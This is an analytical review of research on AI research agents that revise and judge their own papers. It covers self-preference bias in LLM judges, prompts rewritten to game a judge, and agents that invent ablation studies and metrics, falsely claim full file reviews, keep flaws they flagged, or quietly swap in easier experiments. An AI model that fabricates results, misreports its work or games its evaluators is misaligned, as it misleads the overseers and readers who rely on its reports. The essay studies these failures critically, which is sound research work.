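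Hedges disappeared in this experiment but multiplied in Baumann and colleagues' rewritten papers, probably because the revisers were trying to satisfy different demands. Jha and colleagues asked for persuasive text, while Baumann and colleagues' rewriter was answering a review, and reviewers often complain about overclaiming. Adding a hedge can be an improvement if the original claim was too strong, but in both cases the models changed how confident the paper sounded while the evidence stayed the same.

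In the commercial system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a revised prompt raised the share of accepted explanations from 23% to 80%, an extreme case of writing for the critic. The system checked contracts for compliance problems, and a judging model compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. Another model, which was rewriting the system's instructions to raise the score, made the system begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms.

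Wahi treats the whole gain as camouflage because the system's precision did not improve, but another failure in the same paper suggests that some of it may not be. A judge of the same kind rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If this happened often, some explanations that failed before the change were correct, and the new vocabulary only stopped the judge from rejecting them. Even then, the judge's score would not show whether the system had improved. The evidence is also limited, since the test sets with this kind of judge had at most 19 contract clauses each.

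### Readers do value clearer papers

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that text-only revision can please human experts. Its system scores a paper, rewrites parts of it and keeps the best-scoring version. It blocks edits to tables of results. The scoring criteria came from an automated search for questions whose answers help predict how many citations a paper will receive.

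People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in a relevant field compared the original and revised versions of 364 machine-learning papers without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the revised version for 287 papers (79%), and about 74% of the individual votes went to the revision. If the system had learned only to satisfy its own critic, the readers should have been evenly divided.

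But a preference doesn't show how large an improvement is. With OpenAI's o3, the system's own scores rose by 3.3 points for borderline papers and 3.0 for clearly rejected ones. No person scored the papers on that scale, so these gains may still be partly inflated. The readers compared two manuscripts but could not check them against the original experiments. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have introduced subtle errors.

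Zhao and colleagues also note that the rejected papers finished well below the borderline ones. They attribute the gap to weaknesses in method and results that editing can't fix. That is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly, because the rejected papers started lower and gained about as much as the borderline ones. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rejected papers gained more.

Good writing may also be becoming a less reliable sign of good research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the complexity of papers' writing with their later success in peer review. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a model's help, but a lower chance among papers written with it. The comparison is observational, and authors with weaker results may rely on models more. But a research agent's papers are all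 written by a model, so complex prose may mislead a critic that treats it as a sign of good science.

### What changes when the loop can run new analyses

Some revision loops run new experiments as well as editing the text. Vats and colleagues found that one of these, AppliedScientist, resolved 85.3% of weaknesses in execution but only 11.1% of those in the idea.

*HLER*, the economics pipeline, breaks down its review scores by quality. Its reviewer agent can send a paper back for more statistical analysis or for rewriting. The table shows the agent's average scores for the 12 completed runs.

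| Quality | First draft | Final draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.3 | 6.4 | +2.1 |
| Identification | 4.1 | 5.5 | +1.4 |
| Data quality | 5.4 | 6.1 | +0.7 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.8 | +0.7 |
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.5 | +0.3 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 6.3 | +1.5 |

In economics, identification means how well a study's design supports a conclusion about cause and effect. Part of the rise in the identification score is probably real. In 10 of the 12 runs, the first review called for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives other reasonable ways of analyzing the data, and the system can run them. The small change in novelty is also expected, since the research question stays the same throughout the loop. A critic that raised every score after a revision would not produce these differences.

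Other parts of the table are harder to attribute to better research. The revision step reanalyzes data but does not collect any, so the higher score for data quality probably reflects a better description of the same dataset. The overall score also rose about 0.4 points more than the average of the five quality scores. Both were 4.8 for the first drafts, but for the final drafts the overall score was 6.3 and the average was 5.9. The reviewer agent does not have to average the five scores, and it may give clarity more weight.

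One run examined whether education improved the occupations of rural women in China. Over three rounds, the system added analyses, and the paper grew from 5,563 to 7,282 words. Its score for clarity rose from 4.1 to 6.9 and for identification from 3.2 to 5.8. The main analysis compared each person with herself over time, so it could detect an effect only among those whose education changed during the survey. Most adults have finished their schooling by the time they work, and the developers do not report how many people's education changed. If few did, more checks on the same comparison would make the paper look more thorough without making its conclusion much more secure.

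No outside reviewer scored any of the drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and reviewed the papers, which the developers acknowledge makes their evaluation potentially circular. A human researcher chose each question and decided whether the finished paper was good enough to release, but the developers report no human ratings. If economists rated the 12 first drafts and the 12 final drafts blind, with separate marks for clarity and identification, their ratings could show how much of the 1.5-point gain came from better economics.

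## Why would a model be lenient towards its own draft?

When a model critiques its own draft, the critic has the same weights as the author and may overrate text that is typical of what those weights produce. The two roles may also share a context, so that the critic sees the draft as its own earlier turn. If the author made a mistake because the model lacks some piece of knowledge, the critic lacks it too and has no reason to object. Each of these can inflate the draft's score, but they need different fixes. For example, moving the draft to a new conversation removes the shared context but doesn't change the weights or supply the missing knowledge.

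### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that language models prefer their own writing because they recognize it. They fine-tuned models on several tasks, which made the models better or worse at picking out their own summaries. The better a model recognized its summaries, the more it favored them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

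Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered an explanation that doesn't require the model to recognize its own writing. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. If s(y) is the average log probability per token, as in the translation study, perplexity is exp(−s(y)). Judges gave higher ratings to text that had low perplexity for them, whoever had written it. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, so the judge ends up favoring its own output.

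Later tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge model choose between answers in different languages. The judge's preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested both accounts on nine open-weight models. In one task, a judge had to say whether a program would pass each of a set of tests, and a computer could check the answers. The self-preference ratio is the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures divided by the rate at which it wrongly passed failures from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

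Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48, so judges favored their own programs even over similarly familiar ones. The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that judges correctly claimed as their own and 0.72 for those they failed to claim. This fits the recognition account, but a judge may also be more likely to claim a program that looks correct to it. On two other tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, the ratio for low-perplexity text was close to 1, so there was little self-preference for either account to explain.

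### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by subtracting outside "gold" judgments from a model's scores for its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied a similar idea to recent models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practicing doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. Let r(k, j) be the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer, with 1 as the best. The self-preference of model j on one question is

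Dⱼ = (1/7) Σₖ≠ⱼ r(k, j) − r(j, j)

The first term is the average rank given by the seven outside judges, and the second is the rank given by the answer's own author. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

On average, the eight models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With eight answers, about 0.15 places of the average gap is mechanical, because each outside judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt left the average almost unchanged, at 1.26. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it by 0.09, so the preference depended far more on the text than on the name attached to it.

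Counting how often a model prefers its own answer would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also rated its answers best overall, and its self-preference was 0.97 places.

Ansari and colleagues' measure still can't distinguish bias from a difference in standards. A model that values completeness most will write complete answers and rank them highly, and the outside judges may undervalue completeness. The planned check by doctors was unfinished when the paper appeared.

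A model that ranks its own answers highly may also still give them low scores, and a research loop uses scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the others did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. It presumably scored the competing answers even more strictly. A strict critic could therefore strongly prefer its own draft and still score it below the passing threshold.

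### What ResearchArena's reviewers gave their own papers

ResearchArena allows a similar comparison on whole research papers because all three of its agents reviewed every paper. The table shows the average scores Zhang and colleagues report.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

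The agents' scores for their own papers lie on the diagonal and average (4.6 + 3.9 + 5.0)/3 = 4.50. The other six scores average 3.98. To see what the difference means, suppose that each score is the sum of the reviewer's usual level, the quality of the author's papers, and a bonus δ when reviewer and author are the same agent:

score(i, j) = reviewerᵢ + authorⱼ + δ (only if i = j)

Every reviewer and every author appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, so both averages contain the same mix of strict and generous reviewers and of good and bad papers. The difference between the averages is therefore δ, or 0.52 points.

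Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that differences in severity matter much more than self-preference. The average scores that Codex and Kimi Code gave differ by 2.8 points, more than five times the size of the self-preference effect. This is compatible with the finding of self-preference because the balanced comparison removes differences in severity. Zhang and colleagues also note that Kimi Code did not give its own papers its highest scores. That alone wouldn't rule out self-preference, since an agent can overrate its own weak papers and still rank them last.

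In this case, though, Kimi Code does seem to have shown no leniency towards its own papers. We can estimate each agent's severity as a reviewer and the quality of its papers from the six scores the agents gave each other, then use those estimates to predict the scores they gave themselves. Codex scored its own papers about 1.35 points higher than predicted, Claude Code about 0.25 higher, and Kimi Code 0.05 lower. Codex therefore accounts for most of the average gap of 0.52. Kimi Code and Claude Code both rated Claude Code's papers about half a point above Codex's, while Codex rated its own a full point above Claude Code's.

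Codex may have scored its own papers highest because they matched their files most often. Kimi Code's papers matched least often, and Codex scored them lowest. The review instructions called for rejecting any paper whose numbers don't match its results, so a reviewer that enforced this rule more strictly than the others would produce Codex's scores without favoring its own papers. Comparing the three reviewers' scores only on papers that match their files would help settle whether Codex favored its own.

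The table has no error bars. Each average covers 39 reviews, and individual scores from one reviewer had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. That would give the 0.52 estimate a standard error of around 0.15, so random variation between papers is unlikely to explain all of it. But the comparison has only three agents, and their separate estimates range from zero to 1.35, so it can't show how much self-preference a fourth agent would have.

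### When the draft is the critic's own earlier turn

An experiment must keep the text and the judge the same to isolate the effect of context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this with code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models wrote patches for real issues in open-source software and rated how correct the patches were on a ten-point scale. The software's official tests then determined which patches worked.

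The models rated each patch in three settings. In the first, the patch appeared in a user's message in a fresh context, with no sign of who had written it. In the second, it appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same turn.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve shows how many good and bad patches would get through at every possible pass mark. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half:

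AUROC = P(r₊ > r₋) + ½ P(r₊ = r₋)

Here r₊ is the rating of a working patch and r₋ is the rating of a failing one. Random ratings give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. So the chance of ranking a failing patch above a working one rose from about 1% to 8% and then 11%.

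AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would have stayed at 0.99 if the model had added two points to every patch. It dropped because the increase was uneven, with failing patches gaining the most. This is bad for a gate, because the drafts that most need another round get the largest rating increases.

The same model could tell good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in a fresh context, so neither shared weights nor missing knowledge can explain the drop. The conversation format doesn't explain it either, because the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when a model rated another model's patches placed in the same positions.

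Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect. In a related test, models rated the security risk of patches, and average ratings typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. The bias appeared when the model had actually produced the patch earlier in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment in people, who often judge a decision more favorably once they have made it. They suggest that training a model to behave as a consistent agent may also make its evaluations consistent with its earlier actions, but they did not test this.

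They also cite a 2025 study by Tsui and colleagues, in which models corrected errors from outside but left identical errors in their own output. Tsui and colleagues call this a "self-correction blind spot". In the terms used here, the blind spot is closer to an effect of context, because the models knew how to correct the errors.

The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge that couldn't run the tests. The failing patches may have been easy to recognize, in which case the experiment shows a model overlooking faults it could otherwise see. Many faults in a research paper are less obvious. Khullar and colleagues also studied only short conversations, not the many-turn sessions in which a research agent plans, runs and writes up a project. However, the offline judge in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment suggests that context matters over several rounds.

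### Mistakes that neither role can see

A model can be too generous to its own draft even without favoritism, because it avoids most of the mistakes it can recognize when it writes the draft. Suppose a model could make 100 different mistakes in a paper and can recognize 80 of them. While writing, it carelessly makes 8 of those 80, along with 10 of the 20 it can't recognize. When it critiques the draft, it can find at most 8 of the 18 mistakes, or 44%, although it can recognize 80% of the mistakes it could have made.

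*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers was deserved, because those answers were better. Undeserved self-preference was most persistent on questions the judging model had answered badly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to measure how much of this has anything to do with the self. They gave a judge a choice between its own inferior answer and a better one from a reference model, and recorded the probability that it chose its own. They then replaced its answer with an inferior answer to the same question by a different model. The difference between the two probabilities is the part that depends on whose answer it was:

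Δ = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

Over 37,448 comparisons, this difference amounted to only 10.4% of the self-preference that the usual method would have measured. The rest also appeared when the judge had no answer of its own in the comparison. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems 33% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on news summaries like those Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries less often than comparable ones by other models, by about 18 to 23 percentage points. These summary results depend on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

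Some self-preference remained. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong mathematics answers 20 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and the remaining preference was generally stronger in larger models. The results were similar when the researchers used only replacement answers with the same mistake as the judge's own. The judge's agreement with its own wrong conclusion is therefore unlikely to explain all of this preference, and something about the text itself probably contributes.

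A judge's uncertainty could also explain some of the apparent self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' rankings. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad will rank all of them near the middle on average. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, so poor judgment alone would move their own answers up and look like self-preference. It can't explain why the GPT models had the largest self-preference, because their answers ranked above the middle overall and poor judgment would have moved them down. Roytburg and colleagues tested older models, and the stronger preference among recent ones may be a real change.

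Pombal and colleagues' coding results show how much a shared mistake can inflate a model's evaluation of its own work. In a fresh context, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, but only 2% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. Some of the gap arose because GPT-5 made fewer mistakes than the other models, and its mistakes were harder to spot. But even on tests that both its program and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program about five times as often as Claude's.

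One likely reason is that GPT-5 misread a problem the same way when writing a program and when judging it. It would then accept the program that matched its misreading and reject programs that were wrong in other ways. GPT-oss-120B, a related OpenAI model, favored GPT-5's failed programs even more than its own, which fits shared misunderstandings better than self-recognition. But the two models may also write code in a similar style. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 235B showed no self-preference on the same task.

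Models from different companies can also make the same errors when judging. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's output had failed, where the only correct verdict was "not met". Five judges from different model families still agreed more than chance would predict about which of these criteria to pass.

The finding that most apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty doesn't make self-scores in a research loop much more reliable. If a critic accepts a false claim in its own draft because it can't tell that the claim is false, the self-score is too high, whether or not it would have accepted a false claim from someone else.

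Longer reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably reduce any of these biases. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that it helped, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, with self-preference increasing in Qwen models. On the instruction-following task, Pombal and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with low reasoning effort and 1.63 with high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget in their security test and found no consistent effect on self-attribution bias. A model that starts from the same wrong belief and reasons longer may just get better at justifying it.

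### Which causes can make scores rise?

Constant leniency, such as Kimi Code's, makes scores high from the start but doesn't inflate the gain over a loop. A model's preference for its own text doesn't inflate the gain either if that model wrote the first draft, unless revision makes the text even more typical of the model. Tan and colleagues' translation study showed that there is some room for this. There is more room when an agent revises a paper that people wrote, because the text starts further from the model's own style. Adding more of the model's own text doesn't seem to strengthen the preference. In a second experiment, Ansari and colleagues had the same eight models interview simulated patients, and self-preference was 0.57 places with two turns visible and 0.61 with eight, with no clear trend. However, those turns were parts of a consultation, not revisions of an answer.

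Shared context can raise scores over time if the critic first sees the draft without any history and then sees more of the exchange each round. If even the first draft appears as the critic's own turn, most of the bias is present from the start. Self-attribution can then make progress look smaller, because it inflates the scores of bad work most. For example, if a failing patch deserves 3 but receives 6, and the corrected patch deserves and receives 9, the score rises by only 3 points even though quality rose by 6.

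With blind spots, the outcome depends on what the revision adds. Let vₜ be the points that a draft should lose for faults the critic can see, and uₜ the points it should lose for faults the critic can't see. On a ten-point scale,

sₜ = 10 − vₜ and qₜ = 10 − vₜ − uₜ

so the critic's bias is uₜ, and inflation over the loop is u_T − u₀. A draft with v = 3 and u = 2 scores 7 and deserves 5. If the agent corrects every visible fault and changes nothing else, the draft scores 10 and deserves 8, so the whole three-point rise is real. If the agent does this by adding an analysis with a one-point error that the critic can't recognize, the draft still scores 10 but deserves only 7, and one of the three points is inflation. Agents that can run new experiments have the best chance of improving a paper's substance, but each new analysis may also add an error that the model can't detect in either role.

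## What do agents do with criticism they cannot answer by rewriting?

Answering some criticism requires evidence that the project does not yet have. For example, a critic may object that a paper never shows which part of its method produces the improvement, and better wording can't supply that evidence. The agent can run the missing experiment, narrow the claim to what the existing evidence supports, invent the result, or record the objection and leave the claim unchanged.

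If a critic reads only the manuscript and deducts one point for a missing experiment, the agent can regain that point either by running the experiment and getting a result that supports the claim or by inventing the same result. The increase is justified if the result is real. If it is invented, the whole increase is inflation, and the paper is worse because it now contains a false result. Inventing the result is also safer for the score, since a real experiment might refute the claim. Narrowing the claim can remove the objection, but a more modest paper may lose points for significance. Recording the objection leaves the gap visible, so the critic may keep deducting the point.

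### Invented experiments

Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper about the result. Its experiments include ablation studies, which remove or vary one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. After the experiments, Claude Code drafts the paper. GPT-4o reviewers then criticize the draft and Claude Code revises it, for three cycles.

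*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) reports that when these reviewers found the ablation studies insufficient, Claude Code often added studies that had never taken place, and the review score rose. The paper does not report how often this happened or by how much the score rose. The author and the critic were different models, so self-preference can't explain the higher score. GPT-4o saw only the paper and could not tell that the studies were invented. Similar inventions may also explain some of the mismatches between papers and files in ResearchArena.

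The developers tried two countermeasures. They explicitly told Claude Code not to invent data or results when the feedback asked for an experiment that the available information could not support, but with this instruction alone it still tended to fabricate. They also gave it a structured summary of the experiments, with the settings and outcome of each. Miyai and colleagues found the summary particularly important, because the instruction did not work unless the agent also had enough correct information. A likely reason is that a full record gives the agent real evidence to offer, so it can answer a complaint about ablations by reporting one that the draft left out.

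Neither measure solved the problem. For each of three starting papers, a researcher who knew the original work well picked the best of six generated papers. At least two of the three chosen papers still described minor experiments that never took place. The made-up experiments were in the ablations and analysis, not in the main results, so a reader could easily miss them.

DeepReviewer's scores were a poor guide to which papers were truthful. This automated reviewer, which took no part in the revisions, gave one of the chosen papers 6.00 and two rejected versions from the same starting paper 6.25 and 6.50. When the developers read the rejected versions, they found more false numbers and claims than in the chosen paper. Two papers are too few to establish a trend, but an agent that submitted its highest-scoring version would have picked one of the less truthful ones.

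### When the agent states the objection and keeps the claim

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied self-review on a larger scale in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. Their collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 800 runs, in which eight combinations of harness and model each worked on 100 research problems taken from published papers. Six combinations used Claude Code with different models. The other two were Codex with GPT-5 mini and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

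Every run ended with a self-review. Agents were prompted to reread their reports as a skeptical peer reviewer would, and to append a review that named the weakest point in the argument and the evidence that would change the verdict. A judging agent based on Claude Opus 5 then compared each report with its code, logs and data, looking for 45 kinds of failure, four of which concern the self-review.

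| Failure pattern | What the agent does | All 800 runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial self-review | Goes through the checks without real criticism | 39.9% | 18% | 60% |
| Failure to gate critical flaws | Misses a fatal error in its logic or code | 62.8% | 49% | 65% |
| Lack of adversarial perspective | Does not take the position of a hostile reviewer | 38.2% | 19% | 54% |
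| Uncorrected self-awareness | Identifies a severe flaw but delivers the work without fixing it | 82.5% | 84% | 87% |

One run can show several of these patterns. The second and fourth must overlap in at least 45% of runs, which means the agent missed one serious flaw and left another in place after finding it.

In one run, an agent using the model MiniMax-M3 overstated statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real effect, because it used the wrong formula. Its self-review missed the error and praised the calculation as the paper's strongest contribution.

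The review was much better in a run about forecasting the energy a building needs for heating and cooling. The agent compared a simple, interpretable model with a neural network and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical. The network had almost certainly failed to train, so beating it proved very little. The agent said so in its review and called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Fei and colleagues point out that the agent could have fixed the problem with little extra work, by retraining the network or adding a naive forecast for comparison.

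In the notation for the self-refinement loop, the comment cₜ correctly identified the decisive fault, but the next draft yₜ₊₁ was the same as yₜ apart from the appended review. A stricter prompt or a more accurate critic would not have helped, because the agent already had the correct criticism and did not act on it. Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could withhold a report until either the result or the claim had changed, which is the idea behind a verification gate.

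The differences between models also suggest that better criticism is not enough to get flaws corrected. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a superficial review in 18% of its runs and GPT-5 mini in 60%, yet the two models left known flaws uncorrected about equally often. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate of uncorrected flaws, at 60%, but its reviews were also among the most superficial, so it may have had fewer recognized flaws to correct.

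An agent may also lose no marks for leaving the claim unchanged. In one chemistry run, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated how strongly a process favored one of two mirror-image molecules. The result depended on comparison with a control that showed exactly zero preference. In its review, the agent explained that the control's design guaranteed the zero, and that single estimates varied by about 9 units, although the reported effect was only 2. The conclusion still called the effect robust, and the benchmark's automated grader gave it full marks.

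The 82.5% may overstate how often this would happen in a real revision loop. The prompt asked agents to append a review but never told them to revise the report, so an agent that followed it literally could stop after writing its criticism. However, the prompt also asked for a conclusion that hedged honestly when the evidence was weak, so an agent that kept a claim it had just called uninterpretable was not fully following the instructions.

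The judging procedure may also have raised the rates. A checking program normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than three problems in the self-review stage, which encouraged the judge to report problems. On 50 runs that human experts also labeled, they agreed with about 85% of the failures the judge reported. Fei and colleagues treat the rates for these four patterns as less certain than most of the others, because these rates depend on judgments about the agent's reasoning. Even so, uncorrected flaws would be rare only if the errors in the rates were very large.

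Invented results were less common. The judge found fabricated metrics, tables or charts in 15.6% of runs, ranging from 3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36% for Qwen3.7-Max. But no reviewer in AutoResearchEval asked for a missing experiment and then scored the paper again, so its agents were not under the same pressure as the writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist.

### Who decides that the work is complete?

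An agent that believes its work is complete sees no criticism left to answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested this kind of judgment with 15 follow-up projects, most of them proposed by scientists who work or have worked at US national laboratories. Each scientist also listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet, and the agents received these at the start. Nine agents wrote a paper for each project. Whenever an agent ended its session, the harness relaunched it to check its own work, for up to five rounds. The harness stopped earlier if the agent judged the submission complete, using that judgment instead of a score.

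None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Among the failures, 68 falsely claimed that work had been completed and 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 submissions. In 58, they found lenient self-verification, meaning that the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, the agent recognized an unmet requirement but documented or worked around it instead of meeting it. In 21, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

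In one case of lenient self-verification, a mistake in the work carried over to the check. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its schedule included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. The agent kept trusting this result in its later reviews.

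GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, found that its method missed an efficiency target and did worse than the existing method on all three new materials. After substantial attempts to improve its own method, the agent stopped and wrote a paper that included these failures in its results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, since the agent had no time limit and could have tried another approach. Reporting the failures was still a better response than the forecasting agent's. The count of 34 therefore combines agents that honestly reported their failures when they gave up with others that may not have.

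The newest models did better on the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so self-preference may have helped its own papers and perhaps those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also an OpenAI model. The 64 records may also be weaker evidence about the newest agents, because Lee and colleagues describe the records as a sample from only 105 of the 135 submissions.

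A simpler task allows a more exact measurement of false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code for a payments service. Each collection fitted into every model's context. A program counted a file as opened if the agent had read even one line unique to it, a very generous standard.

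In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed to have reviewed everything in 53% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 28%, and admitted that the review was partial in only 20%. The prompts asked agents to report the scope of their review, which they could have done honestly in one sentence. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

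These runs involved no research papers and no revision, but the work resembles artifact-aware review. A critic that opens half of a paper's files and reports a full check may find no fault, and the author then has no reason to change anything. The exact rates depend on the tasks, because Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to demand thorough reading after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

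Dividing the work among subagents did not make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents increased the share of runs in which the agents opened every file. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share in which the agents hid that they had not opened every file rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. A research agent that uses several reviewers may therefore get better coverage but still lack a reliable account of what they covered.

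### Replacing the experiment with an easier one

An agent can also respond to a demand for evidence by running an experiment that only resembles the one it needs. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw this repeatedly in four attempts to produce machine-learning papers. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the ideas, planned the experiments and evaluated the results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Three of the four attempts failed during the experiments or their evaluation.

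One failed attempt was meant to combine a model that predicts its environment with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps. Claude Code then rewrote the program around a simpler standard method and described the change as more efficient. The new program might have run, but it no longer contained the planner that the paper was supposed to test. A reviewer who read only the manuscript could easily miss the substitution.

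The successful attempt produced a negative result. It tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, by measuring how much the meaning of the model's answers varies. The experiments showed that the method had serious limits, and the paper explained why. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions.

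This case shows that a system can turn a disappointing result into a publishable paper, but not that the agents would have done so alone. People ended most of the failed experiments themselves, so the agent that chooses the next step after a failure rarely ran. They also edited the draft twice with Claude Code, the second time to temper overoptimistic claims.

### Agents that gave up attractive claims

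The most encouraging evidence comes from two case studies in which agents could run more experiments after each review. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional GPU credits. A subagent reviewed the work, seeing only the finished PDF and a conference review form, and the agents also sent drafts to outside automated reviewers.

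The agent working on personas first planned a paper whose main claim was that traits learned in one setting transfer to others, but it dropped that claim when an early test found no effect. After the paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first review, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. It also compared its method with a rival under the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new main claim. On the last day it spent nine hours trying another method, which failed, and it recorded the failure.

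The agent working on tabular data abandoned each of its first ideas as the experiments failed, and settled on a negative result. A later test on a second model seemed to reverse that result, but the agent checked the statistics, found an error, and kept its conclusion.

Kirgis and colleagues read the model's raw outputs and all the code the agents had saved. They found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. They were surprised that both agents instead started with more marketable claims and then gave them up.

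The papers were still poor. The researchers who wrote the original submissions scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The subagent never recommended acceptance either, but neither agent responded by rethinking its data or methods. They mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, and one human reviewer described the resulting writing as "dense and heavily hedged". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, so a lack of money does not explain why they didn't rework the research.

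Some of the negative claims were also too strong. The human reviewer of the tabular-data paper objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed. The agent's own final review had made nearly the same point, that six hand-designed statistics could not establish this. This resembles what happened in the forecasting run, except that here the unsupported claim made the result less attractive.

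### Why the results differ

The choice of model can't fully explain why these two agents behaved better than those in AutoResearchEval, because both studies included Claude Opus 4.8. In AutoResearchEval, that model exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results in 86% of runs and left known flaws uncorrected in 84%.

The timing of the review is a more likely explanation. In AutoResearchEval, each run had about four hours, and the self-review was the last step. In the case studies, the agents received reviews while they still had days of work ahead and money for experiments, and they revised repeatedly. The referee also judged each new PDF afresh, so an objection the agent had merely acknowledged could come back in the next round. Neither study varied these features separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

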